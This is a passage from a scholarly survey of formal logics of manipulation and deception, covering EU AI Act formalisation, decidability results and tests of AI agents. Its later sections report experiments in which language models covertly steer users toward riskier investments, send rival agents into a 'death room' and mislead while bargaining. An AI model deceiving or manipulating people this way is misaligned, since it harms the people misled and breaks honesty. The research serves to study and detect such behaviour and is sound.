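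The European Commission has published guidelines on these terms, and the German regulator's page on *Prohibited practices* describes the guidelines as non-binding. According to the law firm Freshfields, they treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence behaviour or objectively aims to, while merely incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. One example of a purposefully manipulative technique is background sound or images that make users anxious. The shop's layout software is a borderline case, because nobody designed the layout to cause anxiety, but the software selected it for its effect on sales. *Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) offers its own definitions of the terms and proposes revisions to make the ban more protective.

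#### What the formalisation covers

Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded parts of the Act in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. They translated deontic logics into its higher-order logic, so that general tools could search for proofs and for countermodels. Their rule for manipulative systems amounts to this:

subliminal(x) ∧ harmful(x) ∧ meant-to-distort-behaviour(x) → O prohibited(x)

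The tools proved that a sample system with all the required properties fell under the ban, and found a countermodel when some of the information was missing.

The rule is much narrower than the Act. It leaves out manipulative and deceptive techniques, distortion that is an effect but not a purpose, and the impaired decision. It resembles the Commission's 2021 draft, which banned only subliminal techniques and required physical or psychological harm. Its conclusion, "x ought to be prohibited", also does not forbid anyone to do anything. It would be better to conclude O ¬E_i use(x) for every agent i, with similar formulas for selling the system and putting it into service.

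Standard deontic logic was sufficient for the encoded bans. Carmo and Jones's logic handled both the bans and the selected contrary-to-duty obligations. Neither has an operator for action, so Lawniczak and Benzmüller also tried temporal deontic STIT logic, which can express what a particular agent ought to see to. The tools proved most of its axioms and refuted none, but could not find a model. The model finder looks only for finite models, and three of the logic's conditions exclude them:

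1. Every world has a later world.
2. If v is later than w and u is later than v, then u is later than w.
3. No world is later than itself.

If there are only finitely many worlds and we keep moving from each world to a later one, we eventually return to a world we have already visited. By the second condition, that world is later than itself, which the third condition forbids.

This prevents the model finder from confirming that an encoded law is consistent or producing a countermodel to a false claim about it. Dropping the first condition, so that time can end, would remove this obstacle. The logic is consistent even with all three conditions, because time without an end satisfies them.

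Lawniczak and Benzmüller instead added agents to Carmo and Jones's logic, with a "sees to it that" operator whose only axiom is that whatever an agent sees to is true. In one version, each type of agent, such as providers, has its own obligation operator. This version could represent contrary-to-duty obligations, but the model finder produced models with at most two worlds. The other version can impose duties on narrower groups of agents, but it had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, and the model finder found only models with a single world. In a one-world model, every agent knows every truth, so a manipulator cannot conceal anything.

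## Proof systems, decidability and complexity

Expressing a rule against hidden influence requires operators for knowledge, action, time and obligation. Logicians have complete proof systems for each of these, and algorithms that test whether a formula is satisfiable. Combining such logics usually preserves completeness and decidability, as long as no axiom links one operator to another. But without linking axioms, one agent's choice could remove another agent's options, and agents could choose between histories before those histories divide.

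The linking axioms cause the difficulties. Some of the conditions behind them restrict models in ways that no formula can express, so completeness has to be proved indirectly. Independence of agents gives models a grid structure, which makes satisfiability much harder to test, and undecidable once the language covers arbitrary groups of agents. The logics of influence and manipulation deal with these difficulties by omitting some features.

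| Logic | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DR-STIT | action, time, independence | knowledge, belief, obligation |
| EVAL | action, time, independence, knowledge, belief | obligation |
| KBE | action, knowledge, belief | time, independence, obligation |

To prove a system complete, logicians usually show that every consistent formula (one the system does not refute) is true in some model. The standard method builds a single canonical model. Its worlds are maximal consistent sets of formulas, which contain no contradiction and contain, for every formula, either the formula or its negation. The proof works if each formula is true at exactly those sets that contain it and the model meets the logic's conditions. DR-STIT, EVAL and KBE each need a change to this method.

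### DR-STIT: replacing the models

The intended models of DR-STIT have two features that its formulas cannot express. No moment lies in its own future, and what all the agents choose together is exactly the overlap of their individual choices. Lorini and Sartor therefore prove completeness for a wider class of models and argue that the same formulas are satisfiable in both classes. Their sketch has four steps:

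1. Replace each agent's list of rational choices with a relation. From a world in a rational choice, the relation leads to every world in that choice, and from any other world it leads nowhere. "If i's choice is rational, i sees to it that" then becomes an ordinary normal operator.
2. Allow time to run in a circle. We can unroll any circle into an endless line of copies, and every formula keeps its truth value.
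3. Allow the joint choice of all agents to be smaller than the overlap of their individual choices.
4. Check that every remaining condition corresponds to an axiom. For example, ◇Rat_i corresponds to the condition that i always has a rational choice. All the axioms have a form that the logician Henrik Sahlqvist identified, for which a general theorem guarantees completeness.

The third step turns a model from the wider class into an intended model by copying worlds. Suppose a moment has two worlds, x and y, and each of two agents has just one choice, {x, y}. The overlap of their choices is also {x, y}, but in the wider class the agents' joint choice can be {x} alone. The construction gives each agent two choices, 0 and 1. If the sum is even, the result is a copy of x, and if it is odd, a copy of y. The agents can now determine together which world is copied, but neither can do so alone, because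 each individual choice leaves both possibilities open. Every formula has the same truth value at a copy as at the original world.

Lorini and Sartor adapt this step from Lorini's earlier temporal STIT logic, but their sketch applies it in the wrong direction. It starts from a model in which the joint choice already equals the overlap, which needs no repair. The step also requires at least two agents. With a single agent, "if all agents together see to it that p, then agent 1 sees to it that p" is valid but does not follow from the axioms, so one would have to add it as an axiom. This gap does not affect influence, which always involves two agents.

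### EVAL: eliminating the action operators

EVAL has an operator δ for every joint action δ, where δφ means that if the agents perform δ, φ will be true afterwards. Evaluating it involves moving to a new model, which the canonical method does not handle well. Bonnet and colleagues avoid the problem with reduction axioms, which rewrite any formula containing δ as an equivalent formula without it. Write occ(δ) for "δ is about to occur". The axiom for knowledge is

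δK_i φ ↔ (occ(δ) → K_i(occ(δ) → δφ))

Each rewriting step moves δ further inside the formula until it reaches a basic proposition, where a last axiom removes it. Suppose John learns from the bot's suggestion that p is true, and p is a fact that δ does not change:

1. We start with δK_j p, "after δ, John knows that p".
2. The axiom for knowledge turns this into occ(δ) → K_j(occ(δ) → δp).
3. Because δ does not change p, this simplifies to occ(δ) → K_j(occ(δ) → p).

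The last formula concerns only the present. It means that if δ is about to occur, John already knows that p is true if δ occurs. A completeness proof then has to cover only formulas without δ. Bonnet and colleagues state the completeness theorem but do not write out that part of the proof.

The axiom for basic propositions needs a small correction. EVAL's rules specify when an action makes a fact true and when it makes it false. If both conditions hold for the same agent's action and no other agent interferes, the axiom implies that the fact becomes true, but the fact stays unchanged in the updated model as defined. The axiom is therefore sound only if the two conditions never hold together. They never do in the example of John, the bot and Ann, and requiring this in general would be reasonable.

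Bonnet and colleagues also conjecture that satisfiability in EVAL is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with input length. They show that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, because EVAL contains the standard multi-agent logic of knowledge, but leave the proof that it is in PSPACE to future work.

Even if the conjecture is true, the input can be long. EVAL defines "next" as a disjunction with one disjunct for each joint action. The medical example has three agents and four actions, which gives 4³ = 64 joint actions, so one "next" expands to 64 disjuncts and two nested ones expand to 4,096.

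### KBE: a canonical model with lists

In KBE, the operators for knowledge, belief and effects are normal, and the canonical method works for them as usual. The operator for deliberate effects, Ed_i, is not normal, so the canonical model needs a list of sets of worlds for it. Leturc and Bonnet use the smallest possible lists. Write ‖φ‖ for the set of all worlds that contain φ. The list for agent i at world w contains ‖φ‖ exactly when w contains Ed_i φ. (The printed definition has E_i in place of Ed_i. That must be a misprint, because every world contains E_i ⊤, so every list would contain the set of all worlds, which KBE forbids.)

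Most of the conditions on the lists follow directly from the axioms. For example, if ‖φ‖ and ‖ψ‖ are both on the list, then w contains Ed_i φ and Ed_i ψ, and by an axiom it also contains Ed_i(φ ∧ ψ). The intersection of the two sets is therefore on the list too.

Negative introspection takes more work. Its axiom states that agents know what they are not deliberately doing. The matching condition is that if a set X is not on i's list at w, it is not on i's list at any world v that i considers possible from w. This condition covers every set of worlds, but an axiom can only concern sets that some formula describes, and a canonical model has far more sets than there are formulas. The proof therefore has two cases:

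- If X is ‖φ‖ for some formula φ, then w contains ¬Ed_i φ. By the axiom, w also contains K_i ¬Ed_i φ, so v contains ¬Ed_i φ, and X is not on the list at v.
- If no formula describes X, then X is not on any list, because the lists contain only sets of the form ‖φ‖.

The second case is easy only because the lists are as small as possible. If we had added sets that no formula describes, we would have had to add the same ones at w and v.

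Leturc and Bonnet do not give an algorithm for satisfiability. However, none of their axioms links the operators of different agents, so KBE for many agents is a collection of separate single-agent logics. An algorithm for one agent would therefore probably extend to any number. The lack of linking axioms also means that KBE does not have the independence of agents property.

### The cost of independence

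A logic is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer about whether a formula is valid. Completeness alone does not guarantee this. A computer can list all the proofs of a complete system, so it will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but if the formula is not valid, the search never ends.

In *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard determined the exact complexity of satisfiability for individual STIT without time. It is NP-complete with one agent and NEXPTIME-complete with two or more. Solutions to an NP-complete problem may be hard to find but are quick to check, while solutions to a NEXPTIME-complete problem can take exponentially long even to write down.

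Independence explains the difference. For two agents it is equivalent to "make do implies settled", or ◇φ → ⟨i stit⟩⟨j stit⟩φ, where ⟨i stit⟩φ is short for ¬[i stit]¬φ. Any world is then reachable from any other by moving once within i's choice and once within j's. The models are grids, with i's choices as rows and j's as columns, and a fairly short formula can require exponentially many of each. If it requires 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, independence requires a world in each of more than a million cells.

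The situation is worse if the language has an operator for every group of agents. A theory of manipulation might want such operators to describe several websites that mislead a buyer together. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved that group STIT with three or more agents is undecidable and that no finite list of axioms, with the usual rules of inference, is complete for it. Undecidability follows from a comparison with a logic of coordinates:

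1. Consider models in which the agents' choices together leave exactly one world open. With three agents, we can then name each world by three coordinates, (x₁, x₂, x₃), one for each agent's choice.
2. The group of everyone except agent 1 fixes x₂ and x₃ but leaves x₁ open. So "everyone except agent 1 sees to it that φ" is true if φ is true for every value of x₁.
3. Operators that vary one coordinate at a time belong to a product logic, S5ⁿ, where n is the number of coordinates. Earlier work had shown that S5ⁿ is undecidable for n ≥ 3.
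4. A formula can require every relevant fact to be something that all the agents together see to. With this addition, any question about satisfiability in S5ⁿ becomes a question about group STIT. An algorithm for group STIT would therefore also decide S5ⁿ, which is impossible.

With two agents, "everyone except agent 1" means agent 2, and the product logic is decidable. With three agents but no group operators, "agent 1 sees to it that" fixes one coordinate and leaves the other two open, so the individual operators cannot vary one coordinate at a time.

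Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, point out that the logic is undecidable even if groups are limited to two agents. Khaitovich (2023), in *Fixing Group STIT*, instead restricts which sets of agents count as groups. If few enough sets count, the logic is decidable and has a finite list of axioms. The restriction also has a philosophical basis, since an arbitrary set of people does not necessarily act as a group. The restriction would suit reasoning about a cartel of sellers, but not searching for unknown conspiracies, where any set of agents might be working together.

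Boudou and Lorini's main result is that individual STIT remains decidable with the temporal operators "next" and "until", though deciding it can take doubly exponential time.

| Logic | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Individual STIT without time, one agent | NP-complete |
| Individual STIT without time, two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Individual STIT with "next" and "until" | 2EXPTIME-complete |
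| Group STIT, three or more agents | undecidable |
| ATL, the logic of strategic ability | EXPTIME-complete |

### A decidable logic of action, time and obligation

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) adds an obligation operator O_i for each agent to a STIT logic with "next" and "until". At each moment, some of an agent's possible actions are allowed, and O_i φ means that φ is true whichever allowed action i performs. An agent's obligations at a given moment are already settled at that moment, so agents can change only later obligations.

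This lets the logic describe legal powers, which the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished from duties. If a seller has made an offer, the buyer has the power to accept it and so create, at the next moment, a duty for the buyer to pay and a duty for the seller to deliver. We can write this as ◇[j]X(O_j[j]pay ∧ O_i[i]deliver), where [j] and [i] are the Chellas stit operators for buyer j and seller i. A seller who manipulates a buyer into accepting gets the buyer to use this power.

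Interpreted systems come from the study of knowledge and time in computer science. Each world is a pair of a history and a time, and the modeller decides which histories exist. Suppose a buyer can refuse an offer every day. If every path through the tree counts as a history, there is a history in which the buyer refuses forever. An interpreted system may omit that history, so the buyer is certain to accept eventually even though refusal is possible on any given day. Rong and Ding leave open which kind of model suits legal reasoning better.

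The canonical method fails for "until". A maximal consistent set can contain "p will be true at some time" together with "p is false now", "p is false at the next moment" and so on forever, because no finite part of this list is contradictory. Rong and Ding deal with this as follows:

1. They take the formula they want to satisfy and collect a finite set of relevant formulas, mostly its parts.
2. They merge worlds of the canonical model that agree on these formulas and whose alternatives at the same moment satisfy the same combinations of them. The resulting model is finite, but a world in it can have several next worlds.
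3. They select the paths through this model on which everything that "until" promises actually happens, and use these paths as histories.
4. They make the joint choice of all agents equal to the overlap of their individual choices, using a general version of the trick with even and odd sums. (Like DR-STIT, the logic needs an extra axiom if there is only one agent.)

Because the model in the second step is finite and its maximum size is known in advance, an algorithm can search through all such models, so the logic is decidable. The search needs doubly exponential memory, but Rong and Ding believe that automata-based methods would lower this bound to 2EXPTIME, the complexity of the logic without obligations. The finite models would also suit automated tools like the one in the AI Act experiments, because that tool could not represent endless time.

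Rong and Ding's result also answers a question that Lorini and Sartor left open, at least for formulas about influence. We can treat Rat_j as a basic proposition and add a formula in Rong and Ding's language which requires that, now and at every later moment, j has a rational choice and rationality depends only on what j chooses. Any DR-STIT formula without the operator "yesterday" then translates into their logic. The influence operator does not use "yesterday", so an algorithm can decide whether any collection of statements about influence is consistent, including statements that forbid influence.

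The logic still cannot express concealment because it has no operator for knowledge. Adding one may not be straightforward, since some logics of knowledge and time on interpreted systems have no complete axiomatization.

### Searching for proofs

The proof systems of DR-STIT, EVAL and KBE are convenient for proving theorems about a logic but not for finding proofs within it. Their main rule is modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. To prove ψ this way, a program would first have to guess φ, which could be any formula. Sequent calculi have a similar rule called cut. In a cut-free calculus, every formula in a proof is part of the goal, so a program can work backwards from the goal without guessing.

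Heinrich Wansing published a calculus for deliberative STIT in 2006, but proof search in it does not always end. According to Lyon's thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021), the first cut-free sequent calculi for STIT with several agents appeared in 2019. These calculi label each formula with the name of a world and record which worlds belong to the same choice. Lyon and van Berkel developed them into methods for automated proof search, beginning with *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019). A failed search produces a countermodel, which is a model in which the proposed theorem is false.

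The main danger is an endless search. Let p be "the sale goes through". Suppose that whatever the seller chooses, the sale might go through, and whatever the buyer chooses, it might fall through:

□⟨i stit⟩p ∧ □⟨j stit⟩¬p

With the seller's choices as rows and the buyer's as columns, every row needs a cell where p is true and every column needs a cell where p is false. Two rows and two columns are enough, with p true on one diagonal and false on the other. But a naive program runs forever, because it adds a new column to make p true somewhere in a row, then a new row to make p false somewhere in that column, and so on.

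Lyon and van Berkel's later paper, *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), shows how proof searches without loop-checking can run into problems of this sort. Their algorithm checks for loops explicitly. This gave the first decidability proof for STIT logics based on terminating proof search rather than a bound on model size. The calculi cover agency and obligation, so they can help with rules about influence, but concealment would also require rules for knowledge.

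### Planning a manipulation

A manipulator may want to know whether some sequence of messages will give the target a particular belief. This is a planning problem, and it can be harder than satisfiability. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that planning is undecidable in dynamic epistemic logic with several agents. A private message can create new uncertainty about who knows what, including uncertainty about what one agent believes about another's beliefs. The models can therefore keep growing, and a suitable series of actions can simulate any computer program. With one agent, there are only finitely many essentially different situations, so a search for a plan will end.

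If a deception can involve any number of messages, no program can determine in every case that it is impossible. A program can still plan a particular lie by trying all plans of up to, say, ten messages, or by limiting how deeply beliefs nest. The framework for cognitive planning by Fernandez Davila and colleagues uses a restricted language to avoid this undecidability.

### Checking a single model

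Model checking is usually much easier than testing satisfiability, because the model is given. A program evaluates the parts of the formula from the smallest to the largest and records the worlds where each is true. The KBE formula for soft manipulation with concealment from knowledge, Ed_i(E_j q ∧ ¬K_j Ed_i E_j q), has seven parts, including the whole formula. Leturc and Bonnet's shopping model has four worlds, so the program records only 28 truth values.

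Testing satisfiability means considering every possible model. Four worlds form 16 sets, so one agent at one world has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible lists of sets. Two agents at four worlds have 2¹²⁸ combinations of lists, or about 3 × 10³⁸, before we apply KBE's conditions or consider any other relation. Good algorithms do not try them all, but testing satisfiability is still much harder than model checking. In ATL, model checking takes polynomial time, while satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete. In group STIT, satisfiability is undecidable, but a program can still check any formula in a finite model.

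An auditor with a model of one website can check whether that website contains manipulation, even in a logic with no general algorithm for deciding validity. A regulator who wants to show that a rule excludes manipulation on every possible website must prove validity, which is harder.

The advantage of model checking shrinks when the description of a model is much shorter than the model itself. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts about a website and its users give more than a billion possible worlds. Boudou and Lorini note that if we describe ATL models in a compact programming language instead of listing their states, model checking becomes EXPTIME-complete too.

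## Applying the definitions to artificial agents

To check a formal model for manipulation, an auditor first has to specify what each agent believes and intends. Some programs store their beliefs and goals as data that the auditor can read. Language models and recommender systems do not, so the auditor has to infer them from behaviour.

### Agents with explicit beliefs

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a deceptive agent in Jason, a programming language in which each agent keeps a database of beliefs. The database records the source of each belief, so a buyer's belief "car 1 is safe" might be marked as coming from the seller. An agent can also store beliefs about another agent's mind, including which inferences that agent draws.

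When their example is applied to a used car, the deceiver, Donald, believes that the car failed its inspection and is unsafe, but wants the target, Ivan, to believe that it is safe. Donald also believes that Ivan infers "safe" from "passed". When Ivan asks whether the car passed, Donald simulates the effect of each answer and finds that only "yes" would lead Ivan to conclude that the car is safe.

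Donald then estimates the chance of success by multiplying three numbers: Ivan's trust in Donald, Donald's communicative skill, and Donald's confidence in its model of Ivan's mind. A cautious deceiver lies only if the result is at least 0.75, and a reckless one if it is at least 0.25. In the worked run, the result is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26, so a cautious Donald admits that the car failed. But Ivan is sceptical and believes the opposite of what it hears from anyone it trusts less than 0.75. Ivan therefore concludes that the car passed and is safe.

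Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception", but it does not fit their own definition of deception, which requires an intention to make the target believe something false. Donald had given up on deceiving Ivan. KBE handles the case better because it can treat Ivan's false belief as an effect of Donald's answer but not a deliberate one. A more sophisticated Donald could deliberately deceive a sceptic by telling the truth, as Ann could with a John who believed the opposite of whatever she said. Sarkadi and colleagues leave such deceivers to later work.

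If Donald lies, an auditor can read in its database that it believes the car failed. Its intention is harder to establish, because its listed desire is that Ivan believe the car is *safe*, whereas Sakama and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intention that Ivan believe the car *passed*. To infer that intention, the auditor needs a further rule that agents intend the steps of the plans they carry out.

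### Four criteria for learned systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for manipulation by systems that learn their behaviour from data. The last column of the table gives the nearest notion in the logics for each criterion.

| Criterion | Meaning | Difficulty in measuring it | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | changing people would increase the system's reward in training | it is often unclear which causal diagram describes the training | none |
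| Intent | the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour serves an objective | researchers do not agree on a test or a threshold | Ed_i in KBE |
| Covertness | people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | asking people about an influence can prompt them to report one | the target's lack of knowledge in KBE |
| Harm | people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise | someone has to choose what to compare them with | roughly, malevolent deception in EVAL |

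The logics have no counterpart to incentives because they describe what an agent does, not how it came to do it. A system can have an incentive that it never acts on, and it can discover manipulative behaviour by trying actions at random. Identifying incentives is still useful to engineers, who may be able to remove them before the system learns to exploit them.

Influence alone is too broad a criterion for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that software that chooses maths exercises is useless unless it changes what students believe. Their criteria do not include falsehood, but they think manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. Guilt trips are a problem for this view, as they are for KBE. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies these criteria to the Act,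 mentions guilt trips as a reason not to tie manipulation too closely to covertness.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent from the intentions of the designers or the user, the purpose of the product, or its foreseeable effects, so lawyers may not need to find intent inside the system.

### Inferring belief and intention

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and colleagues defined deception in causal models of games, using only how agents would behave if circumstances changed. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definitions:

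- An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.
- An agent *intentionally causes* an outcome if, roughly, it would have been just as content with another policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.
- Agent i *deceives* agent j about φ if i intentionally causes j's decision, j falsely believes φ, and i does not believe φ.

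*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) develops the definition of intention. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were guaranteed. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would want to start the fire just as much if the car's destruction were guaranteed.

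The causal test improves on KBE, where the modeller lists the deliberate effects by hand and cannot separate two effects that occur in exactly the same worlds. The causal test can separate them by supposing that one is guaranteed without the other. It also counts the necessary steps of a plan as intended, which is the rule the auditor needed for Donald.

An agent may have several reasons for acting, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another choice just as good. For example, Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax. The set contains all three of these benefits, but not the newsletter that the charity also sends her.

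Ward and colleagues applied the test to a language model by changing the prompt so that the outcome had already happened and checking whether the model's answer changed. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) to make the user say "banana". It steered the conversation towards bananas, and stopped doing so when the user had already said "banana" but not when the user had said "apple".

Another test shows how the method can go wrong, because it is hard to intervene on a prompt in a way that changes only one fact. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It is more likely that the added sentence revealed what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm, than that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, as a naive reading would conclude.

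Ward and colleagues prove that intention inferred from behaviour matches intention defined by the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent behaves optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only when it benefits. They think GPT-4 approximately meets these conditions, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

### One case under three definitions

Sahbane and colleagues' war game allows a direct comparison with the modal definitions. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

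In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Suppose the signaller is weak.

The causal definition classes this as deception. The target holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. So it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. If the target were certain to hold back, the weak signaller would rather retreat and collect the extra 1, so it intentionally causes the target to hold back. The signaller also does not believe that it is strong.

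*EVAL* gives the same result only if the target finds it implausible that a weak signaller would defend. The target would then believe that the signaller is strong, and the signaller would have deliberately caused that belief. If the target treats the 10 percent chance of weakness as plausible, it does not believe either way, and nobody has deceived it. The modeller has to decide whether the target treats that chance as plausible, whereas under the causal definition the target's behaviour settles the question.

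Unlike the causal definition, *KBE* considers whether the target knows about the influence. If strong signallers also defend partly to deter attacks, the target knows that the signaller is deterring it, whether the signaller is strong or weak, and a weak signaller hides only its weakness. *KBE* can then class the case as a credible lie, but not as manipulation.

The causal definition cannot express this distinction as it stands. It covers beliefs about the values of variables, such as "the signaller is strong", but "the signaller is trying to influence me" does not describe the value of a variable. The modal logics remain more expressive for concealment.

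### Experiments with current models

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of three experiments from that year, which studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a policy, investment or health question, then either talked to the chatbot or read cards that argued for one side. The chatbot had a covert goal, such as steering people towards a riskier fund. For one group, its prompt also instructed it to use manipulative techniques, and for another, not to deceive.

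The investment results were the clearest. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65 percent switched after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate, 62 percent after talking to the one given only the goal, and 35 percent after reading the cards. On health, the corresponding figures were 55, 41 and 46 percent, so the chatbot with only a goal did no better than the cards.

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3 percent of the chatbot's responses when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8 percent when it was not, but how often it changed people's minds or actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor way to measure influence. The count is also uncertain, because the language model's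 accuracy was about 95 percent on clear examples but only 57 percent on difficult ones.

The comparison between groups shows that the chatbot changed some people's choices, but not whose, so Lorini and Sartor's operator cannot express the result.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, tested eight models on one another. Four agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that does not have to share it. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent learns which room is deadly. It is told in its prompt that this knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score, but it is not told to deceive.

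The informed agent acted deceptively in 73 percent of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception if it leaves the others uninformed, so their definition is broader than the causal one and closer to what Sakama and colleagues call withholding information. The two Claude models mostly proposed the death room to another agent. Such a proposal, like "Drink Coke", need not assert anything false.

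When all the agents knew that one of them was informed, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. In GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 90 percent to zero. But outright false statements were the main form of deception in 42 runs, up from one in the original game, mostly because the informed agent denied knowing anything.

It is hard to say how often the deception worked. In the original game, at least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94 percent of runs, and in 81 percent even when the informed agent had openly identified the room. Applying definitions that require success, such as those in EVAL and KBE, takes evidence that the target would otherwise have believed or done something else.

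In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained with copies of themselves over groceries. In some trials, one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. A language model rated the informed side's honesty at between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. When only the seller knew both limits, its misleading claims did not win it the larger share of the gains from trade, and the buyer still got between 58 and 70 percent. Training a smaller model to make more money made it a better bargainer but less honest. In *PieArena* (2026), by contrast, models that lied more than their opponents tended to win a larger share.

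The three experiments cover different parts of the formal definitions.

| Condition | Akbulut and colleagues | Casey and colleagues | Miceli-Barone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator's intention | assumed from the prompt | inferred from messages and choices | inferred from messages |
| Target's belief | measured before and after | not measured directly | inferred from messages |
| Target's action | measured | measured | measured |
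| Concealment of the influence | assumed, since the goal was covert | not measured | not measured |

None of these studies applied the causal test of intention. Researchers could apply it to the room game by guaranteeing the informed agent a food room of its own and checking whether it still sent others to the death room. The largest gap is in the evidence on concealment. The closest result comes from Akbulut and colleagues, whose participants rated the policy chatbot's balance and objectivity at 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5, although it was arguing for one side.

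Miceli-Barone and colleagues add that words such as "lying" and "believing" are metaphorical when applied to these models. The causal definitions make these words precise enough to test whether they apply to a model, but don't settle whether a model has beliefs as people do.

### Cooperation and attack

Cooperating agents constantly influence one another through requests, payments and delegation, and a definition of manipulation should not cover ordinary cases of these. KBE excludes open requests and payments, but delegation is harder to exclude. Suppose a customer has a software assistant order flowers from a florist anonymously. The customer deliberately gets the florist to deliver the flowers and deliberately keeps the florist from knowing who is behind the order, so the case satisfies KBE's formula for manipulation.

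One could require instead that the target not know that *anyone* is deliberately getting it to act:

¬K_j(Ed_1 E_j φ ∨ … ∨ Ed_n E_j φ)

The florist knows that the assistant is placing an order, so the customer no longer counts as a manipulator. But by the same reasoning, a company that secretly pays a reviewer to openly urge people to buy its product doesn't count as one either. The cases differ because the reviewer's readers might decide differently if they knew about the company, while the florist would probably deliver the flowers anyway. One can test for this difference in a causal model by revealing to the target who is behind the request and checking whether the target's decision changes.

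Preventing all influence is too crude a safeguard. In another game from Sahbane and colleagues, the signaller sees a number and the target bets on it. Both usually gain from a correct bet, but one time in ten the signaller does better if the target bets on the wrong number. A training method that removed the signaller's influence over the target also removed any reason to report the number. Another method accepted a new policy only if it passed a check for deception, and the resulting signaller always reported the number truthfully.

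EVAL's definition of malevolent deception covers only harm to the person deceived, so it doesn't fully capture false reputation reports. A rival who falsely tells buyers that a seller never delivers may deceive the buyers, but the seller suffers most of the harm. The seller becomes isolated, as in an eclipse attack, except that other agents stay away by choice.

*Fake news through influence models* (Fazio, Graziani and colleagues) models false news by giving each agent a set of beliefs and one statement at each step, with equations that determine the next step. A statement is news if it causes another agent to believe or repeat it. In the paper's example, agent b believes q, and agent a says "if q, then r". One step later b believes r, but b never believes r if a says something else instead.

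Under the formal definition, fake news is news that is false when an agent shares it and stays false, and that the agent either knows to be false or has no belief about. This covers both lying and bullshit. It excludes a rumour of a shortage that comes true because people believe it, and a false report that an agent passes on in good faith. Excluding good-faith reports is right for assigning blame, but stopping a false report from spreading through a network also means dealing with the agents that honestly repeat it.

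### What a verified specification would guarantee

Suppose a shop's assistant must never call a product sound while its database records a fault. If the assistant is a conventional program, a model checker may be able to prove that it obeys this rule in every state it can reach, which testing cannot do. Casey and colleagues altered the internal activations of a smaller model to make it more honest, which reduced deception from 86 percent of runs to none. But with only 49 runs, the true rate of deception could still be several percent.

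The proof would cover only what the rule mentions. The assistant could still tell half-truths, keep quiet about the fault, or repeat an error in the database. Two assistants that each obey the rule could together mislead a customer if one praises the product and the other handles all questions about faults. The proof also would not show that the assistant complies with the AI Act, whose ban depends on the harm a technique is likely to cause.

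Sahbane and colleagues' check for deception is sound and complete, but only for one proposition in a small, single-round game where the target's policy is fixed. It tries every possible setting, which quickly becomes impractical in larger games. Language models are also hard to check because they have no belief entries for a rule to refer to. A developer could instead verify a filter that blocks certain messages, but the guarantee would then apply to the filter rather than the model.

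### The objection from ideal reasoning

Most of these logics assume ideal reasoners, but language models, like people, do not seem to reason ideally. In the room game, 44 percent of the agents that openly doubted an honest warning then entered the death room. In the bargaining experiment, the better-informed side usually got the worse deal, the opposite of what game theory predicts. Logics that make this assumption may therefore be unreliable for predicting who can manipulate whom.

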